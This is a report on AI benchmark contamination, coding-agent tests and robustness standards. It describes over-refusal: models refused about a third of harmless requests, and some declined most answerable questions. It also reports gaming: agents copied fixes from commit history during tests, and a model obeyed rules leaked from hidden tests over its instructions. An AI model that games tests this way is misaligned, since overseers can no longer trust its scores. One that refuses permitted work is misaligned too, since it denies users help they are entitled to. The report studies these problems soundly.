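Wei and colleagues tested their method on pairs of models trained the same way, except that one model in each pair had also seen test questions. They used the clean model's score as the true score. In simulated tests of 500 questions with 30% leaked, the combined estimate was the most accurate in many of the conditions, and simple memorisation predictors worked well with no more than 10 added questions.

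Real predictors are far from perfect, though. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, a predictor based on the text's probability separated leaked questions from clean ones perfectly when the model had seen the leaked ones at least 64 times, but was barely better than chance when it had seen them once. Predictions of what the model would have answered were sometimes wrong by about 20 points on easy or hard questions. The method was not tested on arithmetic, and only a developer can add questions to the training data.

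Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) noticed that when a model has memorised a question, its repeated answers stay close to its single most probable answer. Their method, RailCap, described in *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, needs no access to training. It first records the most probable answer. On each new attempt, it checks whether the last few tokens match a stretch of the recorded answer. If they do, it lowers the probability of the next recorded token to that of the second most probable token, so the model can more easily depart from the memorised text.

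Hou and colleagues also show that a corrected average can be misleading. Suppose a clean model solves each of two questions half the time, and a corrected model solves one 20% of the time and the other 80% of the time. Both average 50%, so the correction looks perfect, but it is off by 30 percentage points on each question. They therefore measure the error on each question and group the questions by how often the clean model solves them. Without the grouping, a method that made the model fail every question could score well when most questions were too hard for the clean model.

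By this measure, earlier corrections were much less accurate than their averages had suggested, and Hou and colleagues report that RailCap had the smallest error. Checking a correction requires a clean copy of the same model. Researchers can train one for an experiment, but one rarely exists for a released model.

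## Coding agents: original, altered and unfamiliar tasks

Even if nobody has a clean copy of a released model, testers can give the model tasks that it can't have seen in training. Much recent work of this kind concerns coding agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them read and edit files, run commands and see the results. Unlike a school-arithmetic problem, which has one right answer, a programming task usually has many right solutions, and a fair test has to accept all of them. A low score can therefore result from a faulty test as well as from the agent's failure.

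### How hidden tests grade a fix

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. When someone reports a fault in an "issue", a developer may fix it and add tests, short programs that run part of the code and check the result. In SWE-bench, an agent receives the issue and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own fix.

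The agent does not see the tests that grade its work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes two sets of tests. Those in the first set fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Those in the second pass both before and after the developers' fix, so they catch changes that break something else. The agent gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

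Some of the original tasks were unfair, because the issue was vague or the tests accepted only one kind of fix. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each task, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it no longer reports scores on it. Models had memorised some of the solutions, and many of the tasks they still failed had faulty tests.

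### Memorised solutions

The code and the developers' fixes in SWE-bench Verified are public. To find out whether models had memorised any of this material, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 was given the task, the tests and the developers' fix, and could vary its approach over 15 turns. Another model judged how much task-specific information each answer contained, and OpenAI also checked for cases where GPT-5 had revealed too much.

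OpenAI reports that all three models could reproduce the fix, or exact details of the issue, for some tasks. In one published example, Gemini 3 Flash received only the identifier of a task about Django, a toolkit for building websites. It described the fault (Django accepted usernames ending in a line break) and gave the exact change to the pattern that checks usernames. The GPT-5.2 example is weaker evidence because the prompt already mentioned that Django should not query the database when the username is missing, and a good programmer could work out most of the fix from that.

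Claude Opus 4.5 quoted word for word a comment and several lines of code that the fix had deleted. These lines were in the old code, which every agent receives, so quoting them is better evidence that the model remembered the project than that it remembered the solution.

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1. If all 31 solutions depended on such knowledge, it would account for 6.2 points of the model's score. OpenAI does not say how many tasks each model could recall, so the evidence shows that solutions leaked but not how much this raised scores.

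### Faulty tests

OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the fix.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention.
- The other 7 had various other faults.

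One of the 49 concerns pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of Python code. The issue is a request to add type information to the diagrams. The hidden tests import a function by the name the developers gave it, `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue, so an agent that solves the problem with a function of another name fails. In an example of the second fault, the developers had fixed three errors in one mathematical function at once. The task description covers only one of these errors, but the tests check all three.

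The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 found difficult. If the remaining 362 tasks have no faults, 16.4% of the benchmark is faulty. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had earlier described the error rate as relatively low. If an agent could not pass any of the 82 faulty tasks without remembered details or lucky guesses, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so there was little room to measure improvement.

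Memorisation raises a score when it lets an agent pass tasks it might otherwise fail, while over-strict tests lower a score by rejecting correct work. The two effects can also combine. If a test requires the name that the developers chose, an agent that remembers the name can pass, while a better programmer who doesn't remember it would fail.

### The withdrawal of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, the company behind GSM1k, had built it with longer and more realistic tasks. When OpenAI applied its questioning procedure to SWE-bench Pro in February, it found some leakage there too, but much less, and no model reproduced a complete fix. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

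OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (dated 8 July 2026 by The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*), this time because of faulty tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, and OpenAI then had them reviewed twice. Coding agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five per task, identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

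Some of these faults, such as overly strict tests or instructions that omit or misstate a requirement, lower scores. Tests that check too little raise scores because they accept incomplete solutions. The engineers assigned this last fault to 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent review assigned it to 4.1%.

Lenient tests may partly explain how the best model scored 80.3% on a benchmark with so many broken tasks. It passed 587 tasks, but even by the lower count, only 531 are not counted as broken, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It may also have guessed or remembered some of the unstated requirements.

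The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports a third problem, which is that some models copied solutions from a project's commit history, its record of past changes. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason. The models found the solutions during the test, so filtering the training data would not have prevented the copying, and neither would correcting the tests. Testers have to block the agent's access to the project's later commits.

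### Writing tasks from scratch

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 tasks from the data company Datacurve. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE avoids several of these problems. Its tasks were newly written for 91 active open-source projects, and the solutions were never submitted to those projects, so the public history contains no fix to memorise or copy. The handwritten tests check what the finished program does instead of how the agent wrote it. The agents have no internet access.

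*MemTrace* (2026), a paper on memory for coding agents, counts 35 tasks in TypeScript, 34 each in Python and Go, and 5 each in JavaScript and Rust. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* gives an example from ABS, a small programming language. ABS already lets users take part of a list by giving a start and an end, and the agent has to add a step size so that users can take every second or third item.

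Early results on DeepSWE ranged from 5% for Gemini 3 Flash to 70% for GPT-5.5, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 58%. These are lower than the best score on SWE-bench Pro, but the difference does not measure memorisation, because DeepSWE tasks are probably harder even for an agent that has seen neither set. Their solutions need about 5.5 times as much code, and their instructions are shorter.

DeepSWE also needed corrections. A June revision removed unreliable tests and began grading each agent's code in a clean, separate environment (*DeepSWE v1.1*, 2026). Pass rates and model rankings changed little, so the earlier results did not depend heavily on these faults.

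Writing tasks from scratch makes the requests new, but the projects are public, and the models may know their code well. A DeepSWE score therefore estimates generalisation error on new requests for popular kinds of software. Many users want this estimate, but DeepSWE is only a mild test of out-of-domain robustness. The tasks also stop being new once other people use them, because developers can train on them or on similar tasks they write.

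### Altering familiar tasks

MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo (2026), tests whether agents that do well on DeepSWE also do well on altered versions of its tasks. It changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 DeepSWE tasks, and updates the reference solutions and tests to match. Some changes are as small as requiring lowercase filenames. Lo and Lo found that many agents scored much lower on the altered tasks.

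*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, which also contains the experiments on leaked questions in base models, repeats the comparison independently with two models:

| Result | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, % | 83.8 | 75.8 |
| Altered tasks, % | 68.0 | 62.5 |
| Drop, points | 15.8 | 13.3 |

Both models ran in the same agent software and made four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one, or about 356 and 178 attempts per model. With this many attempts, the 95% interval for each drop, counting only chance variation between runs, is at most about plus or minus 8 points, so the drops on these 89 tasks are unlikely to be due to chance.

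It is less certain how large the drops would be on other tasks of the same kind. If each task counts as one observation and the two sets are treated as independent samples, the intervals widen to about plus or minus 13 points for DeepSeek and 12 for Kimi. These intervals are probably too wide, because each altered task can be compared with its original.

Both models score lower on the altered tasks, which are close variants of the originals. Kimi still beats DeepSeek, although its lead narrows from 8.0 to 5.5 points.

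### Are the altered tasks harder?

The altered tasks may be harder for any agent, so a drop in success rate does not establish that the models had overfitted to the original tasks. If an agent completes the original task 84% of the time and meets an unrelated extra requirement 90% of the time, it succeeds at both about 76% of the time, a drop of 8 points without any memorisation. A new requirement could also clash with the project's existing conventions, which would make mistakes more likely.

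A suitable control, adapted from the one Zhang and colleagues used for GSM1k, is to give both sets to models released before DeepSWE and to programmers who have seen neither set.

Suppose older models average 70% on the original tasks and 60% on the altered ones. Kimi started from a higher score, and a given increase in difficulty usually lowers a score by fewer points near the top of the scale. On the logit scale, the older models' drop corresponds to a fall from 83.8% to 76.9% for Kimi. Difficulty would then explain 6.9 of Kimi's 15.8 points and leave 8.9 for familiarity. Subtracting the older models' 10-point drop directly would leave only 5.8.

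Another control is to write new pairs of original and altered tasks and keep both secret. No model could have seen them, so consistently lower scores on the altered tasks would come from difficulty. Testers can also read the failed solutions to the altered tasks. If many of them fit the original task instead, familiarity is a better explanation than difficulty.

Even if difficulty couldn't explain a drop in scores on altered tasks, the drop wouldn't show what the developers did. Qin and colleagues distinguish "benchleaking", where a benchmark's test examples enter the training data, from "benchmaxxing", where a developer optimises for the benchmark without training on those examples. Both practices can produce high scores on the original tasks and lower scores on altered ones.

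### Stating rules from hidden tests

There is more direct evidence of leakage for Kimi-K3.1-Pro from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent carries out on the command line, which also uses hidden tests. Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) found that in 23.3% of its attempts, the model stated rules that appear only in these tests as if they were part of its instructions. The previous model, Kimi-K3, never did so. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, Kimi-K3.1-Pro still followed the original rule.

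Qin and colleagues ran similar checks on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In one task, an agent has to harmonise a melody for four voices in the style of Bach. The instructions do not specify each voice's pitch range, but the hidden tests do. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges used in the tests.

They made one attempt at each task and counted the tasks in which each model stated at least one apparent hidden rule:

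| Situation | Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Kimi-K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 (14.3%) | 1 of 63 (1.6%) |
| When the researchers started its reasoning with a list of instructions | 34 of 66 (51.5%) | 6 of 66 (9.1%) |

An automatic judge decided what counted as a hidden rule and may have made mistakes. Some matches could also be good guesses. Choral music has conventional ranges for each voice, so a model that knows music theory could come close without having seen the tests. Kimi-K3's results give a rough idea of how often guesses and judging errors produce a match, although a newer model may be better at guessing.

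The edited tasks are stronger evidence, because a model that had only guessed a rule would probably stop following it once the instructions contradicted it. The model may have learned the rules from copies of the test files in its training text, or from reward-based training on these tasks, in which it would have earned rewards only by passing the tests. In either case, the finding concerns Terminal-Bench and does not by itself explain the drop on MaxxBench.

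### Languages with little training text

A larger departure from the training data is to keep the problem the same but require a programming language that few people use. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, did this with five "esoteric" languages, which their inventors made as puzzles or jokes:

- Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their values.
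- Befunge-98 places its commands on a grid, and the program can run across it in four directions.
- Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.
- Unlambda has no variables and builds everything from functions.
- Shakespeare programs are plays, in which flattering and insulting adjectives set the values.

The benchmark, first published in March 2026 and revised in May, has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty. The easiest include adding two numbers, and the hardest include the Josephus problem, which is to find the last person left in a circle when every nth person is removed. Each problem has six hidden tests, and a program must pass all of them.

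The problem descriptions do not depend on a programming language, so Sharma and Chopra also gave the same 80 problems to the same models in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in both languages, and Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5 solved 79. Each model's esoteric-language score can therefore be compared with its in-domain score on the same problems, whereas the tasks in the MaxxBench comparison are not matched for difficulty.

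For the esoteric languages, the models received documentation and short examples but could not use tools or search the web. The table gives GPT-5.4's results at its highest reasoning setting. The second column counts GitHub projects labelled with each language, as a rough measure of how much code exists. The last column comes from *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), a follow-up by the same group in which the model worked as a coding agent.

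| Language | GitHub projects | Documentation only, % | Best prompting method, % | Coding agent, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100 | 100 | – |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0 | 1.2 | – |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

No prompting method brought accuracy close to the level in Python. Adding three solved examples raised accuracy by less than one point on average across the five models. Letting a model see its program's output and revise the program up to five times helped more, and produced the 11.2% on Befunge-98. Adding a second model to comment on the errors brought no further improvement. Even with the best method, the models solved only problems from the easiest level.

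The kind of mistake depended on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid programs that did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70% to 100% of its attempts failed before the program could start. In Whitespace, for example, models kept writing visible characters even when the instructions forbade them.

### Scarce text or difficult languages?

Sharma and Chopra attribute the low scores mainly to the lack of training text. Their main argument is that difficulty alone does not usually push leading models to near zero, since these models have solved mathematical olympiad problems and do well in less common practical languages such as Rust. But models can work on olympiad problems in familiar notation, whereas in Brainfuck they must build even multiplication out of single steps. A programmer who knows Brainfuck well would still find this slow and error-prone.

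The number of GitHub projects does not explain the order of the scores either. Whitespace has more projects than Befunge-98 and over ten times as many as Shakespeare, but it is the only language in which no model solved anything. Sharma and Chopra concede that they cannot prove the cause. They suggest an experiment that would invent a language, keep its complexity fixed and vary how much of it a model sees in training.

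### What changed when models became agents

In early tests, coding agents that could run an interpreter, the program that executes the code, were roughly twice as accurate as prompting alone, but the best score was still only 13.8%, on Brainfuck. The follow-up study in June 2026 covered six agents and four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda, and reported far higher scores. The agents could edit files, run programs and submit each solution to the hidden tests up to three times.

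GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%. GPT-5.4's improvement can't come from newer training data, because the May results are also for GPT-5.4. Most of it must come from the tools and the chance to use them over many steps.

The strongest agents often used Python to generate code in the unfamiliar language, a technique called metaprogramming. For Brainfuck, they wrote a generator with reusable parts for operations such as copying or comparing numbers, ran its output, corrected the generator and tried again. When the researchers banned metaprogramming, performance fell on Brainfuck and Befunge-98, where programs are long and a small error can break them. Written advice about the technique did little to help other agents. Working helper code raised the scores of mid-performing agents but not those of the weakest.

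These results considerably weaken the case that the models could not apply their problem-solving ability outside familiar languages. GPT-5.4 had to understand Brainfuck well enough to build a reliable generator for it. But it worked mostly in Python, so a 98.8% score doesn't show that it can write Brainfuck directly. The agent's score is the relevant one for a user who only needs a working program.

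*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming*, the study's web page, reports that the six agents were within 6.6 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified but up to 88 points apart on these tasks. The weakest, Kimi K2.5, averaged 11.3%. Scores on the familiar benchmark gave little indication of which agents would adapt, just as BERT models with equal scores on MNLI had very different scores on HANS.

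### Why agents did well in MoonBit

MoonBit is a young programming language intended for practical use, with little public code for models to train on. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-AGI*, a February study, asked agents to build 22 complete programs in it from official specifications. The tasks include readers for common file formats, a decoder for ZIP files and a solver for logic problems. Each needs roughly 1,000 to 10,000 lines of code. The four strongest models completed these numbers of tasks:

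| Model | Easy (of 6) | Medium (of 8) | Hard (of 8) | Total (of 22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 6 | 8 | 5 | 19 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 | 7 | 4 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |

Agents succeeded in MoonBit while models scored near zero in the esoteric languages, but the conditions were very different. The MoonBit agents had a compiler (a program that checks the code and makes it runnable) and a tenth of the tests, and they could search the web. They could also submit their work repeatedly and learn whether it had passed the hidden tests. The models in the first EsoLang-Bench experiments had at most five revisions and no tools of their own. With tools, GPT-5.4 also did very well in the esoteric languages.

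The languages also differ in how much they help a programmer. MoonBit's compiler catches many errors before the program runs, such as an unhandled case. Its main features are familiar to anyone who knows a modern language such as Rust, whereas Brainfuck and Whitespace resemble almost nothing else. Solved examples seem to help more when a language resembles a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite a 2025 study in which examples raised accuracy in Pyth, a relative of Python, from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples made almost no difference in the five languages that Sharma and Chopra tested.

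The MoonBit tasks were also less novel than the language. Programs that read CSV files exist in nearly every other language, so an agent can reuse a familiar design. The researchers fixed the function names in advance, which avoids the problem with the `get_annotation` test in SWE-bench Verified.

Weaker models did badly in MoonBit, as they did in the esoteric languages. Six of them attempted only the six easy tasks, and none completed more than two. All-or-nothing grading exaggerates the gap between weaker and stronger models. Kimi K2.5 completed two tasks but passed 92% of the individual tests on average. Claude Opus 4.6 failed the task of reading YAML, a common format for settings files, because it did not pass one of the 345 tests.

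The study comes from the MoonBit project's own code repository, so its authors may have an interest in showing that agents can use the language. The results also lack a matched baseline. The change of language lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate by about 14 percentage points if it could build all 22 programs in Python, but had no effect on the rate if it would fail the same three tasks there. Zhang and colleagues could measure the difference by giving the same specifications, tests and number of submissions to agents working in Python.

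## Trustworthy AI: why rules and tests ask for steady accuracy

Regulators and buyers have to decide whether people should use an AI system, usually before they know what inputs it will receive. Many of them therefore count steady accuracy under changing conditions as part of what makes a system trustworthy, alongside safety, fairness and privacy.

### Robustness in official rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The framework treats robustness and generalisation as one property, a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST took this wording from a vocabulary by ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies.

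The definition concerns changes in performance, so a model that is barely better than chance on every dataset would satisfy it. NIST defines reliability separately, as the ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. To meet both definitions, a system has to reach a required level of performance and maintain it when conditions change.

Neither definition specifies the level or which conditions matter, as CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out in an article on AI reliability. Someone has to choose a metric, test conditions and a pass mark before a system can be tested against the definitions.

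Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers, the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name, must meet this requirement and report the system's accuracy and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. High-risk systems include those for hiring, exam marking and credit scoring, as well as safety components of products such as machinery. Article 15 does not cover a general language model by itself, but it does cover a hiring tool built on one.

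Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 sets no pass mark, so providers and standards bodies still have to work out what "appropriate" means for each use.

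### Two definitions for language models

Surveys of language model research define robustness more broadly than NIST does. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines it as a model's ability to maintain its performance, reliability and "adherence to intended behaviour" when inputs, contexts or data distributions vary. Intended behaviour includes safety and fairness as well as accuracy. The paper lists seven dimensions of robustness, including resistance to deliberate attacks, out-of-distribution generalisation and tolerance of typing errors.

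A definition this broad is hard to turn into one score, because the dimensions can conflict. Kumar and Mishra mention that training a model to be fairer may reduce its out-of-distribution generalisation, and that enforcing consistency too rigidly could make it less able to adapt to new inputs. They also define robustness more formally as the degree to which an output stays "stable or correct" when the input changes. Stability and correctness are different properties, since a model that always gives the same wrong answer is stable.

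Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*, keep the two apart in a formula. Let X and Y be the original inputs and right answers, and X′ and Y′ the altered ones. A robust model should make the following sum small even for the worst alteration:

L(X, Y) + α · L(X′, Y′) + β · d

The first two terms are the model's losses on the original and altered inputs, and *d* is the distance between its results on the two. The developer decides how much accuracy and steadiness count by choosing the weights α and β.

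The three invented models from the start of this report show the effect. Here the loss is the error rate, *d* is the difference between the two error rates, both weights are 1, and the alteration is each model's worst out-of-domain dataset. Model A has a sum of 0.08 + 0.32 + 0.24 = 0.64, model B has 0.14 + 0.20 + 0.06 = 0.40, and model C, the near coin toss, has 0.45 + 0.46 + 0.01 = 0.92. B is best because its sum is lowest. C would overtake it only if the developer raised β above about 11, so at ordinary weights this definition favours steadiness but still requires accuracy.

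For out-of-distribution inputs, Zhang and colleagues accept either the right answer or "NotKnown", which means that the model declines to answer. They apply this only to inputs within a set distance of the original distribution. A model that declined every such question would meet the condition as literally stated, so a test based on it also has to check how often the model declines.

### Turning the definitions into scores

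Trust benchmarks are collections of tests that score a model on several properties at once. *DecodingTrust* (2023), an influential early example written for OpenAI's GPT models, covers toxicity, stereotypes, adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness, privacy, machine ethics and fairness. *From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a retrospective on six years of a workshop on trustworthy language processing, calls *DecodingTrust* one of the first holistic evaluation protocols for proprietary models.

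The out-of-distribution part of *DecodingTrust* tests how models handle unusual writing styles, whether they recognise questions beyond their knowledge, and how unusual solved examples in the prompt affect their answers. For the style test, a program rewrites sentences from a sentiment test in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic writing or a tweet. It also adds typing errors, extra spaces and similar changes. The rewriting is meant to keep the sentiment, so the right label should stay the same.

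*aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) reuses this test in a larger benchmark covering 121 models and nine properties. The 20 models with the best overall scores have out-of-distribution scores between 82.4 and 91.6 out of 100. These scores measure the level of accuracy, not the drop from the original sentences. Averaged over models, the best and worst categories within the test are 13.6 points apart, the smallest gap among the nine properties. The gap is 47.0 points for resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules.

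The high scores are weaker evidence of robustness than they may seem. The styles of Shakespeare, the Bible and tweets are unusual for a sentiment dataset, but they are common on the web, so the pretraining data probably included them. The task is also the same in every version. A model could do well on this test and still fail on specialised documents of a kind that was rare in its training data. Rewriting a mildly positive sentence can also make it sound ambiguous, so an answer marked wrong may be reasonable.

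### Questions about events after training

Questions about news events that happened after a model was trained are a stronger test of how it handles unfamiliar material, because the answers cannot be in its training data. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used such questions to compare reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate steps before answering, with ordinary chat models of matching sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

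One set of questions dates from 2023, within the training period of every model. The other dates from August to December 2025, after all of their training data had been collected. Kini and colleagues counted refusals as well as right answers. A good model should answer the 2023 questions and decline most of the later ones, since it cannot know the events. These are the averages, in per cent:

| Models | 2023 questions: correct | 2025 questions: correct | 2025 questions: declined |
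|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat models | 6.31 | 5.22 | 24.52 |
| Reasoning models trained with RL | 6.39 | 3.77 | 16.66 |
| Reasoning models trained with SFT | near 0 | near 0 | 77.39 |

The SFT models look the steadiest if judged only by the drop in accuracy, because they got almost nothing right in either period. They also declined 73.55% of the 2023 questions, so they were not distinguishing between what they could and could not know. The RL models attempted more of the questions they should have declined. Another group, trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, declined only 8.15% of the 2025 questions.

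All the accuracies are very low, partly because the models are small and an answer had to match the reference exactly. The earlier test in *DecodingTrust* was multiple-choice, which is easier. The instruction to provide the exact answer and no other information may also have discouraged refusals. Declining to answer a later question is also not always right. For example, one from November 2025 asks which illness could be more severe in the US that year because of a new virus variant and low vaccination rates, and a well-informed person could guess influenza without reading the news.

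To look for a cause, Kini and colleagues measured how far training had shifted the models' answers, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of how many times more probability a reasoning model assigns to its own answers than the original model does. For models with 1.5 billion parameters, it was 294 on these questions after SFT and 8 after RL. The large shift fits the SFT models' blanket refusals, but the divergence sums over every token, so longer answers alone can raise it. Kini and colleagues present it as a warning sign, not proof of a cause.

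Developers seldom publish evaluations of out-of-distribution robustness. Kini and colleagues checked technical reports for eight models or model families, including GPT-4, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3, and found no such evaluations.

### The case for steady accuracy

The argument for making steady accuracy a requirement rests on three premises:

1. Developers cannot know in advance all the conditions in which people will use a system.
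2. A high average can hide a domain in which the system does badly.
3. People decide whether to release or buy a system on the basis of earlier tests, so the results of those tests have to carry over to later use.

If these claims are true, a developer who reports a good score under one set of conditions should also show that accuracy holds under others.

The premise about unknown conditions is strongest for general chatbots, because no developer could have included the news of late 2025 in training data collected before then. The premise is weaker for a system with a narrow task and controlled inputs, such as a program that reads one company's standard forms.

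A high average can hide poor accuracy on one group. Suppose a benefits office uses a model to sort 100,000 letters a year. The model sorts 96% of ordinary letters correctly, but only 40% of the 5,000 letters from people who write in a second language. Its average accuracy is 93.2%, which sounds acceptable, but it gets 3,000 of the second-language letters wrong, and these make up 44% of its errors.

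Averages over different properties can hide just as much. GPT-5 scores 3.8 points better overall than its predecessor GPT-4o but 21.7 points worse on privacy in the results from Deniz and colleagues. Rankings also depend on how the properties are weighted. Deniz and colleagues ranked the 15 leading models with six sets of weights, each meant for one kind of user, such as hospitals or programmers. Switching from one set to another reversed 27% of the comparisons between pairs of models, and GPT-4o's best and worst ranks were 13 places apart.

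Earlier test results may stop applying when the model itself changes. Deniz and colleagues report that further training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lowered one model's score on adversarially altered text from 56.9 to 2.6. A buyer who relied on tests from before this training would have greatly overestimated the model's robustness to such text.

The three premises support a minimum level of accuracy in every condition more than they support equal accuracy in all of them. Suppose a task requires 90% accuracy. A system with 99% accuracy on letters and 92% on e-mails is better than one with 92% on both, even though the second is steadier, because its lower accuracy on letters helps nobody.

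The third premise also supports predictability more than constancy. In the reading-comprehension experiments, models lost an average of 17 points on Amazon reviews, but their scores stayed close to a trend. A buyer who knew the trend could have estimated a new model's accuracy on such reviews fairly well. Constant accuracy is the simplest kind of predictable accuracy and the easiest to write into a rule.

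### A steady level can be a low one

One objection is that a requirement for steadiness rewards models that are evenly poor, as the SFT models were in the news test.

This objection is decisive against any rule that measures only the drop in accuracy. It is much weaker against the rules described above, because Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy as well as consistency, and NIST pairs robustness with reliability. The formula from Zhang and colleagues also penalises errors on the original inputs.

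A tester can meet the objection by setting a minimum accuracy for each dataset and allowing for sampling error. If the minimum is 90% and a dataset has 1,000 independent questions, a system has to score about 92% for its whole 95% confidence interval to lie above the minimum. Choosing the minimum is harder, because an accuracy of 90% could be very useful for sorting customer suggestions but unacceptable for checking drug doses.

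### When declining is better than answering

A requirement to keep accuracy steady could also push developers to make a model answer every question, even though a confident wrong answer may be far worse for the user than no answer. If a test counts refusals as errors, a model that guesses will usually score at least as well as one that declines to answer when unsure, because some guesses are right.

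Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −*c*. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. It should answer only if

p > c / (1 + c)

The confidence threshold for answering is 50% when a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and 80% when it does four times as much harm. A model that follows this rule will sensibly answer fewer questions in an unfamiliar domain, but its accuracy over all questions will fall.

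On the news test's 2025 questions, the ordinary chat models gave an answer that did not match the reference about 70% of the time, compared with about 80% for the RL models and 23% for the SFT models. If avoiding wrong answers is the priority, the SFT models did best on these questions, because they often declined to answer. On the 2023 questions, the same tendency made them nearly useless.

A model that refuses harmful requests may also refuse harmless ones. Claude 3.5 had the highest safety score, 99.3, among the leading models that Deniz and colleagues tested, but it scored only 67.2 for answering harmless requests, so it refused about one in three. Across all the models, those that resisted jailbreaks better tended to answer fewer harmless requests, though the correlation was moderate (−0.39).

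The objection therefore changes what testers should measure, but steadiness is still needed. Testers can report the share of questions a model answers in each domain and its accuracy on those it answers. A model that answers 95% of familiar questions and 40% of unfamiliar ones, with 90% accuracy on both, is steady in a way that helps users. If unanswered questions were counted as wrong, its accuracy would fall from 85.5% on familiar questions to 36% on unfamiliar ones.

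### A finite list of datasets cannot stand for all use

Passing a list of tests may show little about a model beyond its performance on those tests. One reason for doubt is that, in sentence inference, results on different out-of-domain datasets are only weakly related, and the relations change. The research described by CSET gives another reason.

A Stanford team evaluated more than 500 image models on three tasks: recognising animal species, classifying cancer in medical images, and identifying land use from satellite photographs. They measured five things:

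- accuracy on data like the training data;
- accuracy on data that differs somewhat, such as scans from another hospital's equipment;
- the ability to recognise data of an entirely different kind, such as a new type of tumour;
- whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right;
- resistance to deliberately altered images.

Almost all the training changes tested improved only one of the five measured properties. For example, adding slightly edited copies of the training images helped the model handle somewhat different data, but did not clearly improve its confidence estimates or its ability to recognise entirely different data. CSET concludes that improving the measured properties may leave unmeasured ones, including performance in real use, unchanged.

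Pretraining was the main exception. It improved the combined reliability score by more than 10%, mostly by making models more robust, but slightly reduced accuracy on familiar data. The tests used image models, so the result may not hold in detail for language models, nearly all of which are pretrained anyway.

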